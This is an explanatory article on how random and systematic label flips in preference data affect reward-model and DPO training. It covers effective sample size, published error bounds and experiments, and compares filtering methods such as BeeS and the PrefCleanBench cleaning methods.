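If labels flip at random, a short calculation converts a noisy dataset into an equivalent number of clean pairs. Count a label as +1 when it favours response A and −1 when it favours response B. If 60 of every 100 clean labels favour A, the average label is +0.2. A flip rate of ε turns an average of $\mu$ into

$$(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon(-\mu) = (1-2\varepsilon)\mu.$$

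At ε = 0.25 the average falls to +0.1, so A gets 55 labels in 100. The flips halve the average, but its standard error stays at about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ labels. An average of +0.2 is two standard errors from an even split with 100 clean labels, while an average of +0.1 needs 400 labels to be two standard errors away.

In general, $n$ noisy pairs carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$$

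clean ones. This number is the effective sample size.

| Flip rate ε | Signal left (1 − 2ε) | Noisy pairs needed per clean pair | Effective size of 5,000 noisy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 4,050 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3,200 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 1,800 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 1,250 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.25 | 800 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 | 200 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 100 | 50 |

A small noisy dataset therefore has less information relative to a larger clean one from the same source than their sizes suggest. With a flip rate of 0.25, 5,000 pairs are worth 1,250 clean pairs, so a clean set of 60,000 has 48 times as much information, though only 12 times as many pairs. If training on the 5,000 still gives an equally good model, the labels alone can't explain it. Perhaps the larger set was well past the point where gains flatten, or the 5,000 pairs were unusually informative, or the method drew on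 another model's knowledge. It is more realistic for a small, carefully labeled dataset to match a large, noisy one, since 60,000 pairs with a flip rate of 0.35 are worth only 5,400 clean pairs.

By the same formula, a label with a flip rate of 0.1 carries 2.56 times as much information as one with a flip rate of 0.25, so it is worth paying up to 2.56 times as much for it. If new pairs cost little to produce, labelling three different pairs once each is better than having three people vote on one pair. When each person errs independently 25% of the time, the majority is wrong 15.6% of the time, and the three votes together carry as much information as 0.47 clean pairs. Single labels on three different pairs would carry as much as 0.75.

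The multipliers in the table are too low for clear-cut pairs. Clean labels for such a pair nearly all agree, so flips add variation as well as weakening the signal. For example, if the reward margin is 2, the better response wins 88% of clean labels. At ε = 0.2, measuring that margin with the same precision takes 5.2 times as many labels, instead of 2.8. Finding out only which response is better still takes just a few labels.

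Flips also distort what a model learns, and more data does not correct this. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, show that the usual reward-model and DPO losses fit the noisy win probability instead of the clean one. For the pair with a margin of 2, a flip rate of 0.2 lowers the win probability from 88% to 73%, a margin of about 1. At this flip rate, the learned margin cannot exceed $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, however one-sided the true preference is. The better response still scores higher as long as the flip rate is below 0.5, so the distortion matters little for ranking two responses. It matters more in reinforcement learning, which weighs the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

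### An error bound with the same factor

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved a guarantee for DPO with a loss corrected for the flip rate. The average true reward of the trained model falls short of the optimal model's by at most an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ is the number of parameters that training adjusts. To keep the shortfall below a fixed level, $n$ has to grow in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, the same multiplier as in the table.

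The proof assumes that clean labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that every label has the same chance of being flipped, and that the developer knows this chance. In practice, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation. The proof also assumes that the policy is log-linear, so training only changes the weights on a fixed set of features, as when only a language model's last layer is trained.

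The starting model's responses must also cover the features well. If they never differ in politeness, for example, the labels can't show how much people value politeness. When the collected pairs have poor coverage, the bound gains a second term that shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many pairs. Cleaner labels don't reduce this term because it doesn't contain ε.

The ratio of two upper bounds is a guide to how many extra pairs noise requires, not an exact figure, because each bound only limits how badly a method can do. Training on clean data may beat its bound by more or less than training on noisy data does. The bounds are also loose. They contain a factor γ, the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins the model can produce. γ is at most 1/4 and falls exponentially as the range of possible margins widens. For a moderate range it is about 0.018,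 which raises the required number of pairs about 200-fold compared with γ = 1/4. The bound therefore can't usefully predict how many pairs a real model needs, but it indicates how that number changes with ε. The information calculation supports the same factor, because it shows that no unbiased estimate of the margin can have a smaller multiplier for close pairs.

### Why well-separated preferences tolerate noise

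Im and Li find a similar factor for the ordinary DPO loss and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. They measure error by how often the trained model ranks a new pair wrongly. Their theorem covers random flips, and they obtain nearly the same result for noise from uncertain annotators by calculating an equivalent flip rate.

In their setup, the model represents each prompt as a point on a high-dimensional sphere. There are two possible responses, each a single token. One is better for half of the prompts and the other is better for the rest, and the two groups of prompts form two clusters. A parameter γ (unrelated to the slope in the previous bound) measures how tight the clusters are. The theorem applies if

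$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of training pairs. The share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is then very likely to be at most

$$c\,\exp\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right),$$

where $d$ is now the number of dimensions and $c$ is a constant. The clusters must also be far enough apart, and training must stop after a limited number of steps.

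The flip rate appears in the condition but not in the error, so noise below the threshold does not weaken the guarantee. Increasing $N$ from 200 to 2,000 shrinks the distance between the threshold and 0.5 by a factor of 2.6. Solving the condition for $N$ shows that, for loose clusters, the number of pairs must grow at least as fast as $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$, ignoring logarithms. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ is the same as before, but clusters that are not tight require more pairs.

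This happens because training places a boundary between the two clusters, and random flips tilt it. The flips bring the average positions of the two labelled groups closer together but, on average, don't change the direction from one to the other. The tilt is random and shrinks as the number of pairs grows. If the clusters are tight and far apart, a tilted boundary still passes between them and ranks nearly every new pair correctly, but if they overlap, even a slight tilt causes mistakes. With 512 dimensions, the exponential term is about $10^{-15}$ when γ = 1, but 0.47 when γ = 1/8, which is hardly better than guessing.

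Im and Li simulated this with 512-dimensional points and a linear model. They used 200, 600 and 2,000 points, varied γ from 1/8 to 2, raised the flip rate ε from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.025, and averaged 100 runs for each setting. Accuracy fell slowly at low flip rates, then dropped roughly linearly towards 50% as ε approached 0.5. It withstood higher flip rates when there were more points or tighter clusters. The exchange rate predicts more specifically that 2,000 pairs with a flip rate of 0.34 should do about as well as 200 clean ones. Im and Li compare the shapes of the curves and do not convert them into numbers of labels.

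They also fine-tuned Llama models on Anthropic's persona datasets, which consist of statements that do or do not fit a given trait. They measured separation as the distance between the average internal representations of the two kinds of statement. In Llama 3.1 8B, this distance was 5.1 for "desire to remove safety precautions" and 18.3 for "willingness to make acausal trades". Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for the second trait than for the first.

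Of the three models, Llama 3.2 3B was the least robust on both traits and had the lowest separation (3.3 and 10.3). The instruction-tuned 8B model was the most robust and had the highest separation (7.2 and 19.5). Three models are too few to distinguish the effect of size from that of training. In Shen, Sharma and Qin's experiments on Anthropic-HH, the 7B base model lost more accuracy from flipped labels than two much smaller models, so a larger model is not always more robust.

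### Noise on top of noise

Most experiments add flips to labels that people or AI systems have already made, and some of those labels are wrong to begin with. If the existing flip rate is $\varepsilon_0$ and a researcher reverses a random share $\varepsilon_1$, the total is

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_0(1-\varepsilon_1) + (1-\varepsilon_0)\varepsilon_1.$$

The first term counts wrong labels that stay wrong, and the second counts correct labels that become wrong. With 25% existing noise and 20% added flips, the total is 20% + 15% = 35%. This is less than the sum of the two rates, 45%, because a quarter of the added flips land on wrong labels and correct them.

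Signal factors multiply. Existing noise of 25% leaves half the signal, and adding 20% noise leaves 0.6 of that half, which gives a signal of 0.3 and an overall flip rate of 0.35. Adding 20% noise therefore divides the effective sample size by 2.8 whatever the existing noise. But if 25% of the original labels are wrong, the "clean" arm of the experiment has already lost three-quarters of its effective sample size. A small drop in performance from added flips shows that the method tolerates extra noise, but not how much better it would do with clean labels.

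Wang, Liu and colleagues warn that a dataset can contain noise even at a manual flip rate of 0%. Changing the source of the labels may not help. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) applied a tool for detecting label errors to several preference datasets and found suspect pairs in all of them, whether people or AI systems had labelled the data. Im and Li chose the persona datasets over Anthropic-HH because they wanted a cleaner starting point. Labelling every pair with a gold reward model avoids the problem, since the gold model's ranking is correct by definition.

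### Experiments with added flips

In 2024, Gao and colleagues used gold labels in this way. They used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on summarisation and dialogue, and raised the noise rate from 0 to 50%. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons at 45% noise, but fewer than half at 50%. Effective sample size follows a similar pattern, falling to 16% of the original at a flip rate of 0.3, 4% at 0.4, and zero at 0.5.

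In their 2026 experiments, Wang, Liu and colleagues used newer models and the original labels. The table gives win rates for the standard losses against the starting model, as judged by GPT-5. For the reward-model rows, the reward model picked the best of 20 responses from the starting model.

| Model | Dataset | Method | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Anthropic-HH | Reward model | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
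| Llama 3.2 3B | Anthropic-HH | DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TL;DR | Reward model | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TL;DR | DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | Anthropic-HH | Reward model | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | Anthropic-HH | DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | TL;DR | Reward model | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | TL;DR | DPO | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

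In every row, the second 20 points of added flips lowered the win rate more than the first. The exchange rate predicts this, because the first 20 points divide the effective sample size by 2.8 and the next 20 divide it by 9. If the win rate rises with the logarithm of the effective size, the second loss should be a little over twice the first. For the reward models, the average losses were 4.4 and 10.1 points, a ratio close to the prediction. For DPO they were 7.1 and 10.0, so moderate noise did more harm than the formula suggests. This check is rough, because it uses only four settings per method and assumes a logarithmic curve.

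A full test of how many extra pairs make up for label noise has to vary the noise rate and the number of pairs together. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) varied them separately, testing error rates from 5% to 38% with 40,000 labels, then 5,000 to 40,000 labels with the noise setting fixed. This design can't show whether noise does more harm in a small dataset.

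Aouad and colleagues varied both the number of comparisons, $M$, and the label noise when they tested their law that the improvement in reward grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$. The law also held with Bradley–Terry noise, but they suspect that noisy data needs more comparisons before errors average out and the pattern becomes clear. In their proof, they score each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins. As the number of comparisons grows, the expected difference in reward between the top-scoring response and the truly best one shrinks to zero.

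Their curve also shows how noise can greatly reduce the effective sample size but only slightly reduce quality. Their noise changed 33.6% of the labels, and random flips at that rate would divide the effective sample size by about 9. If the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve applied to random flips, which the theorem does not cover, the improvement would be about 9% smaller with 300,000 pairs and 15% smaller with 3,000. The loss is proportionally larger for the small dataset because the curve is steeper there.

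Researchers can also measure an exchange rate without estimating the flip rate, by changing the size of one dataset until training on it gives the same result as training on the other. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) did this on Anthropic-HH with labels from a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. DPO on labels from a probe trained on 500 pairs matched DPO on between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels.

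### Where the exchange rate fails

The formula assumes that label errors don't depend on what is in the pair. Suppose that in a quarter of pairs the better response is the shorter one, and that annotators wrongly choose the longer one 60% of the time. They make random mistakes on 10% of the other pairs. The overall flip rate is 22.5%, which the formula converts to 3.3 noisy pairs per clean one. But in the first group the signal factor is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, so the labels favour the worse response on average. The majority of 100 such labels may still favour the better response by luck, but the majority of 10,000 will almost certainly favour the worse one.

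*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies this reasoning to the annotators' condition. If working conditions or recent reading push many annotators in the same direction on certain prompts, a reward model will probably learn the shift as if it were a preference. Reinforcement learning can then make the bias more visible in the model's responses. The argument rests mostly on how reward models learn, with supporting evidence from other kinds of machine learning that more data does not reliably prevent a model from amplifying bias.

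In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2026), Xu, Ye and colleagues flipped labels with a probability that depended on the lengths of the two responses. They used DPO to train Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on about 42,500 pairs from HH Golden, a variant of Anthropic-HH in which the chosen responses are much better than the rejected ones. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on clean test pairs from 98.9% to 93.5%, but the win rate against the starting model fell from 87% to 34%. By the formula, the flipped dataset was still worth 27,200 clean pairs, so the loss of information can't account for the drop in win rate. On UltraFeedback, flipping 10% of the labels lowered the win rate by 7 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO overfits more when chosen and rejected responses come from clearly different sources, as they do in HH Golden.

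Some systematic errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2 ratings of how much better one response was than another. Shifting the ratings along the scale left average accuracy on RewardBench between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without added noise. Random label noise steadily lowered accuracy, to 53.2% when every label was random. Accuracy in the Safety category stayed high under most of the noise, while Reasoning and a category of difficult chat questions suffered more. This fits Im and Li's finding that well-separated preferences are easier to learn from noisy labels.

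Label errors can also do very different amounts of harm at the same flip rate. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) compared several kinds of noise at a flip rate of about 25% in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task. A method that learned only from comparisons scored 262 with clean labels, 258 when the errors fell on near-ties, and 70 when they were random, independent of the options. The same method kept 98% of its score with only 1.5% of the labels. By the exchange rate, flipping 25% of the labels at random should do as much harm as discarding three-quarters of them, but here it did far more harm than discarding 98.5%. Adding a critic, a component that learns to predict future reward, removed the damage from random flips, so part of the harm came from the training method rather than the labels.

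Gao and colleagues found no such contrast in language models. Random flips, errors concentrated on close pairs, and errors from an imprecise reward model did similar harm at the same noise rate. Part of the reason may be that when the noise rate is high, some errors must fall on pairs that aren't close. LunarLander is also very different from text generation, so their result is the better guide to preference data for language models, although they used small models and only two tasks.

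The formula also counts every pair equally. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information a clean label carries about the margin is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the better response wins. A label on an evenly matched pair carries 14 times as much information as a label on a pair with a margin of 4. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that, with a fixed annotation budget, pairs with smaller predicted margins gave better results. The study used simulated labels and assumed that every pair costs the same to label, although people take longer to judge closely matched pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends putting more effort into constructing each comparison when human labels are scarce, and collecting more comparisons when labels are cheap.

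*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a seed set brought almost no improvement. By the formula, those pairs would be equivalent to 480,000 clean ones even with a flip rate of 0.4. The reward model still had room to improve, because its performance rose steadily when the developers added curated pairs instead. Random flips alone therefore probably don't explain the result. The uncurated pairs may have had systematic errors, or they may have taught the model little that it needed to learn.

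## Can a filtered part of a noisy dataset beat the whole?

A model trained on a well-chosen part of a preference dataset might do better than one trained on all of it, because some pairs teach the model little and others teach it the wrong thing. Several research groups report this result, in some cases with only about 2% of the pairs. To interpret it, readers also need to know how well a model trained on a random subset of the same size does, and how many labels the filter required.

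### How BeeS chooses pairs

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called BeeS (Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection). It calculates two reward margins for every labelled pair and keeps the pairs where both are high.

The first is an implicit margin, which is how much more DPO training raises the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. Deng and colleagues train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs drawn at random from the dataset, then calculate the margin for every pair in the full dataset. They use this small model only to measure margins, and the final training can use a larger one. They consider this safe because implicit margins from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters correlate strongly.

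The second is an external margin, from a public 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that other developers had trained on different preference data. The two margins correlate only weakly. Many pairs with a high implicit margin have a strongly negative external one, and the reverse is also common.

To combine the margins, Deng and colleagues first put each margin $m$ on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{\text{clip}(m, L, U) - L}{U - L}.$$

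The clip function replaces values below $L$ with $L$ and values above $U$ with $U$. They set $L$ to −2 and choose $U$ close to the top of the range, where few pairs remain. The combined score is

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose that $U$ is 8. A margin of 7 becomes 0.9, and a pair with two such margins scores 0.99. If one margin is 7 and the other is −1, the score falls to 0.5. If the other is −2 or lower, the score falls to 0, so one strongly negative margin can rule out a pair. The formula assumes that the two margins are independent evidence about the true preference. The score can rank pairs, but it is not a real probability, because a margin of 0, which favours neither response, becomes 0.2 in this example instead of 0.5.

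The last step is to keep the pairs with the highest scores, as many as the developer wants to train on.

### Why large margins might offset noise

Deng and colleagues justify preferring pairs with large margins by arguing that annotator errors shrink a reward model's parameters. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features and that annotators add a random error to the true margin before choosing. Suppose a pair has a true margin of 2 and the error is equally likely to be +2 or −2. Annotators choose the better response 98% of the time when the error is +2 and 50% of the time when it is −2, for an average of 74%. A model that doesn't account for the error would estimate a margin of only 1.05 from that average. The learned weights therefore shrink toward zero, and they reach zero if the error is so large that the labels become random.

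Selecting pairs with large noisy margins has the opposite effect. The error in these pairs is unlikely to have reversed the preference, but it is more likely than usual to be positive, so the pairs look more clear-cut than they are. In the example, if only the pairs with a noisy margin of 4 were kept, the model would learn a margin of 4 when the true one is 2. Deng and colleagues call this inflation and argue that it can compensate for the shrinkage, though the two need not cancel exactly. They add that training needs regularisation or early stopping, because if the selected labels are all consistent with one another, the model can lower its loss indefinitely by scaling up its weights.

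As with random flips, shrinkage changes the scale of the rewards but not which of two responses scores higher. In DPO, a developer can correct the scale by lowering β, since halving it changes the optimal model exactly as doubling every reward would. If shrinkage were the only harm from noise, this would be enough, and no pairs would need to be discarded. A lower β helped in one of Deng and colleagues' experiments. With β at 0.01 instead of the usual 0.1, 3,000 selected pairs gave about the same result as a full dataset 20 times as large. In other runs, the low value made models produce repeated or garbled text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points.

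An experiment with ordinary reward models also suggests that scale matters. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on Anthropic-HH, used it to calculate the size of each pair's margin, and trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest margins. On test pairs, these models picked the labelled response about as often as models trained on random subsets, but with more confidence. Reinforcement learning with the filtered reward models still gave better results. For Llama 2 7B, the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses was 89.8% with the 60% of pairs that had the largest margins, 80.1% with all pairs, and 80.5% with the best random subset. Two other models showed the same pattern, with the best results at 40% and 50% of pairs. Lin and colleagues tried several subset sizes and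 reported the best, which gives the filtered and random subsets an advantage over the single full-data run.

### BeeS beside random subsets

In their first comparison, Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets. GPT-4 judged the win rates.

| Training pairs | TL;DR | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 46.5% | 84.25% | 82.86% |
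| 2,000 with the largest external margins | 66.25% | 82.25% | 91.18% |
| 2,000 with the largest implicit margins | 30.75% | 92.25% | 89.81% |
| 2,000 chosen by BeeS | 83.25% | 90.25% | 91.68% |
| Full dataset | 36.75% | 92% | 80.99% |

On TL;DR, BeeS used about 2% of the 92,858 pairs and beat the full dataset by more than 46 points. However, 2,000 randomly chosen pairs also beat the full dataset, by almost 10 points. Every run used the same learning rate and made two passes over its data, so the model trained on the full dataset got about 46 times as much training, which may have been too much. BeeS's lead of nearly 37 points over the random subset is better evidence for the method. On UltraFeedback, random pairs again did slightly better than the full dataset.

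On Anthropic-HH, the full dataset scored 1.75 points higher than BeeS, a difference that chance could easily produce with 400 test prompts. BeeS scored 6 points higher than the random subset. The table also supports combining the two margins. Alone, the implicit margin did worse than random selection on TL;DR, and the external margin did worse than random selection on Anthropic-HH, while the combination did well on all three datasets.

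The second comparison used Llama 3 8B and 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the data. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length control adjusts for GPT-4's bias toward long answers. In Llama-UltraFeedback, an instruction-tuned model wrote five new responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst.

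| Training pairs | UltraFeedback, Base | UltraFeedback, Instruct | Llama-UltraFeedback, Base | Llama-UltraFeedback, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.61% | 22.92% | 9.61% | 22.92% |
| 6,000 at random | 12.33% | 22.74% | 11.58% | 31.51% |
| 6,000 with the largest implicit margins | 19.33% | 29.71% | 18.88% | 33.71% |
| 6,000 chosen by BeeS | 19.53% | 30.03% | 21.67% | 36.36% |
| Full dataset | 17.32% | 28.64% | 19.92% | 32.31% |

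This is the fairer test because the full dataset beat the random subset in all four columns, so the extra pairs did help the baseline. BeeS still scored 1.4 to 4.1 points higher than the full dataset and 5 to 10 points higher than the random subset. Deng and colleagues did not repeat their runs, so the smallest leads over the full dataset might not appear again. They report similar leads for Mistral and Qwen models.

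Filtering also helped when the model generated new responses in each of three rounds. Training on 5,000 of each round's 20,000 pairs raised the final length-controlled win rate from 29.0% to 32.3% for the Base model and from 44.5% to 48.5% for the Instruct model.

### What the filter needed

BeeS can score a pair only after someone has labelled it, because the direction of both margins depends on which response was chosen. Selecting the 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs used for training therefore required all 61,135 labels, plus those used to train the Skywork reward model. The Skywork labels contributed little on this dataset, where the implicit margin alone did nearly as well, but calculating that margin still required every UltraFeedback label.

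BeeS thus gets a better result from the same labels but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. It also shortens training: an 8-billion-parameter model took about nine hours to train on the full dataset with four A100 GPUs, so training on 10% of the pairs should take about an hour, not counting the time to score the pairs.

The selection rule also limits what the labels can add. BeeS keeps a pair when two models' predictions already agree strongly with its label, so a developer could have taken the labels for those pairs from the models.

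### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

Deng and colleagues tested their own method, while Yeh and Li compared 13 methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Most of the 13 build on other researchers' work, but the committee methods come from an earlier paper by Yeh, Li and colleagues. Each method has a rule for flagging unreliable pairs, and most remove the flagged pairs or flip their labels.

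- **LLM judge:** GPT-4o scores both responses and flags the pair if the rejected one scores higher.
- **Reward gap:** Eight reward models, trained on the dataset itself, score each pair, and the method flags the 10 to 40% with the lowest average margins.
- **Committee:** Six public reward models vote on each pair. One version flags a pair if more than half of them favour the rejected response, and the other only if all six do.
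- **Prompt tags:** A tagging model lists the topics and tasks in each prompt. The method keeps 6,000 prompts, chosen for either complexity (many tags) or diversity (tags not yet covered).
- **Instruction-following difficulty (IFD):** A language model measures how much the prompt helps it predict the response. One version removes pairs whose chosen response has an unsuitable score, and the other compares the scores of the two responses.

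Yeh and Li fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO, using the cleaned data for both steps. The table gives the average reward that a separate reward model assigned to the trained model's responses. Values are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | – | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
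| LLM judge | Remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| LLM judge | Flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Reward gap | Remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap | Flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Committee, unanimous | Remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Committee, unanimous | Flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| Committee, majority | Remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
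| Committee, majority | Flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Tags, complexity | Remove | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
| Tags, diversity | Remove | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |
| IFD of chosen response | Remove | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |
| IFD difference | Remove | 5.817 | 3.992 | 7.105 | 6.750 |
| IFD difference | Flip | 5.327 | 4.065 | 5.228 | 5.496 |

Cleaning raised the average reward in only 22 of the 52 cases. The benchmark's other measure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o preferred the cleaned model's response or called a tie. This rate was above 50% in 45 of the 52 cases. But the break-even point is also above 50%, because two equally good models would both exceed 50% when ties count as successes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, unanimous removal had a win-or-tie rate of 52.5% although the average reward had fallen by almost half.

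#### Removing or flipping

Five of the flagging rules come in two versions, one that removes flagged pairs and one that flips their labels, which gives 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Removal had the higher average reward in 16 of them. To see why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority committee had flagged. Many had poor prompts, which flipping the label doesn't fix. These included a bare greeting, a vague question, and a request for product descriptions without any information about the products.

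Flipping also turns every correct label that the filter flags by mistake into a wrong one, so whether it beats removal depends on the filter's accuracy. We can compare the two by effective sample size. Suppose 2,500 of 10,000 labels are wrong at random and a filter flags 2,500 pairs. If 60% of the flagged labels are wrong, removal leaves 7,500 pairs with 1,000 wrong labels, equivalent to about 4,030 clean pairs. Flipping leaves 10,000 pairs with 2,000 wrong labels, equivalent to 3,600. If 80% of the flagged labels are wrong, flipping is better, with the equivalent of 6,400 clean pairs against 5,630 for removal. The two methods are equal when about 68% of the flagged labels are wrong.

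#### One judge or several

Removing pairs by a majority vote of the committee gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. Yeh and Li conclude that several judges are better than one. They found that the committee and GPT-4o disagreed mostly about pairs whose responses were similar in quality, including pairs in which both were harmful. They argue that a single judge has to pick one response, so it keeps such a pair about half the time, while a divided committee is more likely to remove it. This doesn't follow from the voting rule. If six models voted at random, at least four would favour the rejected response only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than a single judge.

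The results for the unanimous committee are also hard to explain. Any pair that all six models flag is also flagged by a majority, so the unanimous rule removes only some of the pairs that the majority rule removes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average reward was 6.3 without cleaning, 3.3 after unanimous removal and 8.5 after majority removal. Removing the most suspicious pairs therefore lowered the reward sharply, yet removing them along with less suspicious ones raised it. Two other reward models ranked the three trained models in the same order, so the scoring is probably not the cause. Training runs may vary a good deal for reasons unrelated to cleaning, in which case the smaller differences in the table mean little. On UltraFeedback, one of those reward models scored the uncleaned version higher than all 13 cleaned ones.

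Majority removal is still the best-supported method in the benchmark because it also had a win-or-tie rate of at least 65% on every dataset. It is cheap compared with labelling. Scoring Anthropic-HH with the committee took less than six hours on four H200 GPUs, and having GPT-4o judge the same pairs cost about $350, against roughly $108,000 for human labels.

#### How much to remove

Yeh and Li state that removing between 20% and 30% of the data works best, and note that this matches the noise rate in datasets such as Anthropic-HH. They tested four shares with two of the removal methods. The table gives the average reward, with the best share for each method in bold.

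| Dataset | Method | No cleaning | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | Reward gap | 6.001 | 6.143 | 5.931 | **6.333** | 6.057 |
| Anthropic-HH | IFD difference | 6.001 | **6.060** | 5.784 | 5.817 | 5.798 |
| UltraFeedback | Reward gap | 4.109 | **3.992** | 3.889 | 3.842 | 3.731 |
| UltraFeedback | IFD difference | 4.109 | **4.165** | 3.719 | 3.708 | 3.992 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reward gap | 6.318 | 5.998 | **6.482** | 5.884 | 5.870 |
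| PKU-SafeRLHF | IFD difference | 6.318 | **7.105** | 6.322 | 6.929 | 6.719 |
| HelpSteer2 | Reward gap | 6.509 | 5.657 | 6.534 | 6.401 | **6.544** |
| HelpSteer2 | IFD difference | 6.509 | 5.814 | 6.561 | **6.750** | 6.705 |

The best share was 20% or 30% in three of the eight rows, or in five of the eight by win-or-tie rate. Chance alone would predict four of eight, so these results do not support a general rule. On UltraFeedback, removing pairs by reward gap never matched the uncleaned dataset, and the average reward fell with every further cut.

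The comparison also has no random subsets. Removing 30% of the pairs changes both data quality and training length, and we can't separate the two effects without testing a random 30% cut.

### Are difficult pairs harmful?

BeeS and the reward-gap method both discard pairs that are hard for a model to rank. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that such pairs do harm even when their labels are correct. They split a dataset in half, train a model on one half with DPO, and calculate its loss on each pair in the other half. They repeat this with new splits, average the losses, and call a pair difficult if its average loss is high. The order of difficulty is stable. In 40 runs with four models and different training data, the order in which the models learned to rank 300 test pairs was much the same.

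Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters performed better when trained on the easiest half of UltraFeedback than on all of it. Training on the easiest 60% of a curated set of 7,000 pairs from Argilla also beat training on the full set. Presenting the easy pairs in order of difficulty added little, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones. Selective DPO, which applies this filtering, raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16% compared with standard DPO.

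Gao, Li and colleagues tested whether wrong labels explain why the difficult pairs hurt performance, since a model trained on mostly correct labels should have a high loss on a reversed one. They flipped the labels of the most difficult 40% of the Argilla pairs. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs, and they concluded that label noise is not the main cause. The test rules out that most of these labels are reversed, but many could still be nearly random, because flipping a random label produces another random label. Near-ties and pairs with two bad responses would have labels like this.

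Gao, Li and colleagues' explanation is that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. In Qwen 2.5 models trained on the Argilla data, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% with 3 billion parameters to 81% with 14 billion. This fits their explanation, but larger models might also just be better at ignoring bad labels. A result from Deng and colleagues is some evidence against a capacity limit. They trained on the pairs with the most negative margins, which Gao, Li and colleagues would class as difficult, and the loss fell about as quickly as on pairs with large positive margins. The resulting models were much worse. Training on pairs with the most negative implicit margins gave a win rate of 32% on Anthropic-HH, compared with 84% for random pairs. The models learned the negative-margin pairs easily, but this trained them to produce responses that the judge rated as worse.

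#### What counts as difficult

Part of the dispute comes from different definitions of difficulty. Gao, Li and colleagues define the most difficult pairs as those where a trained model contradicts the label. Other researchers mean pairs whose two responses are nearly equal in quality, or pairs whose responses the model being trained can't yet tell apart.

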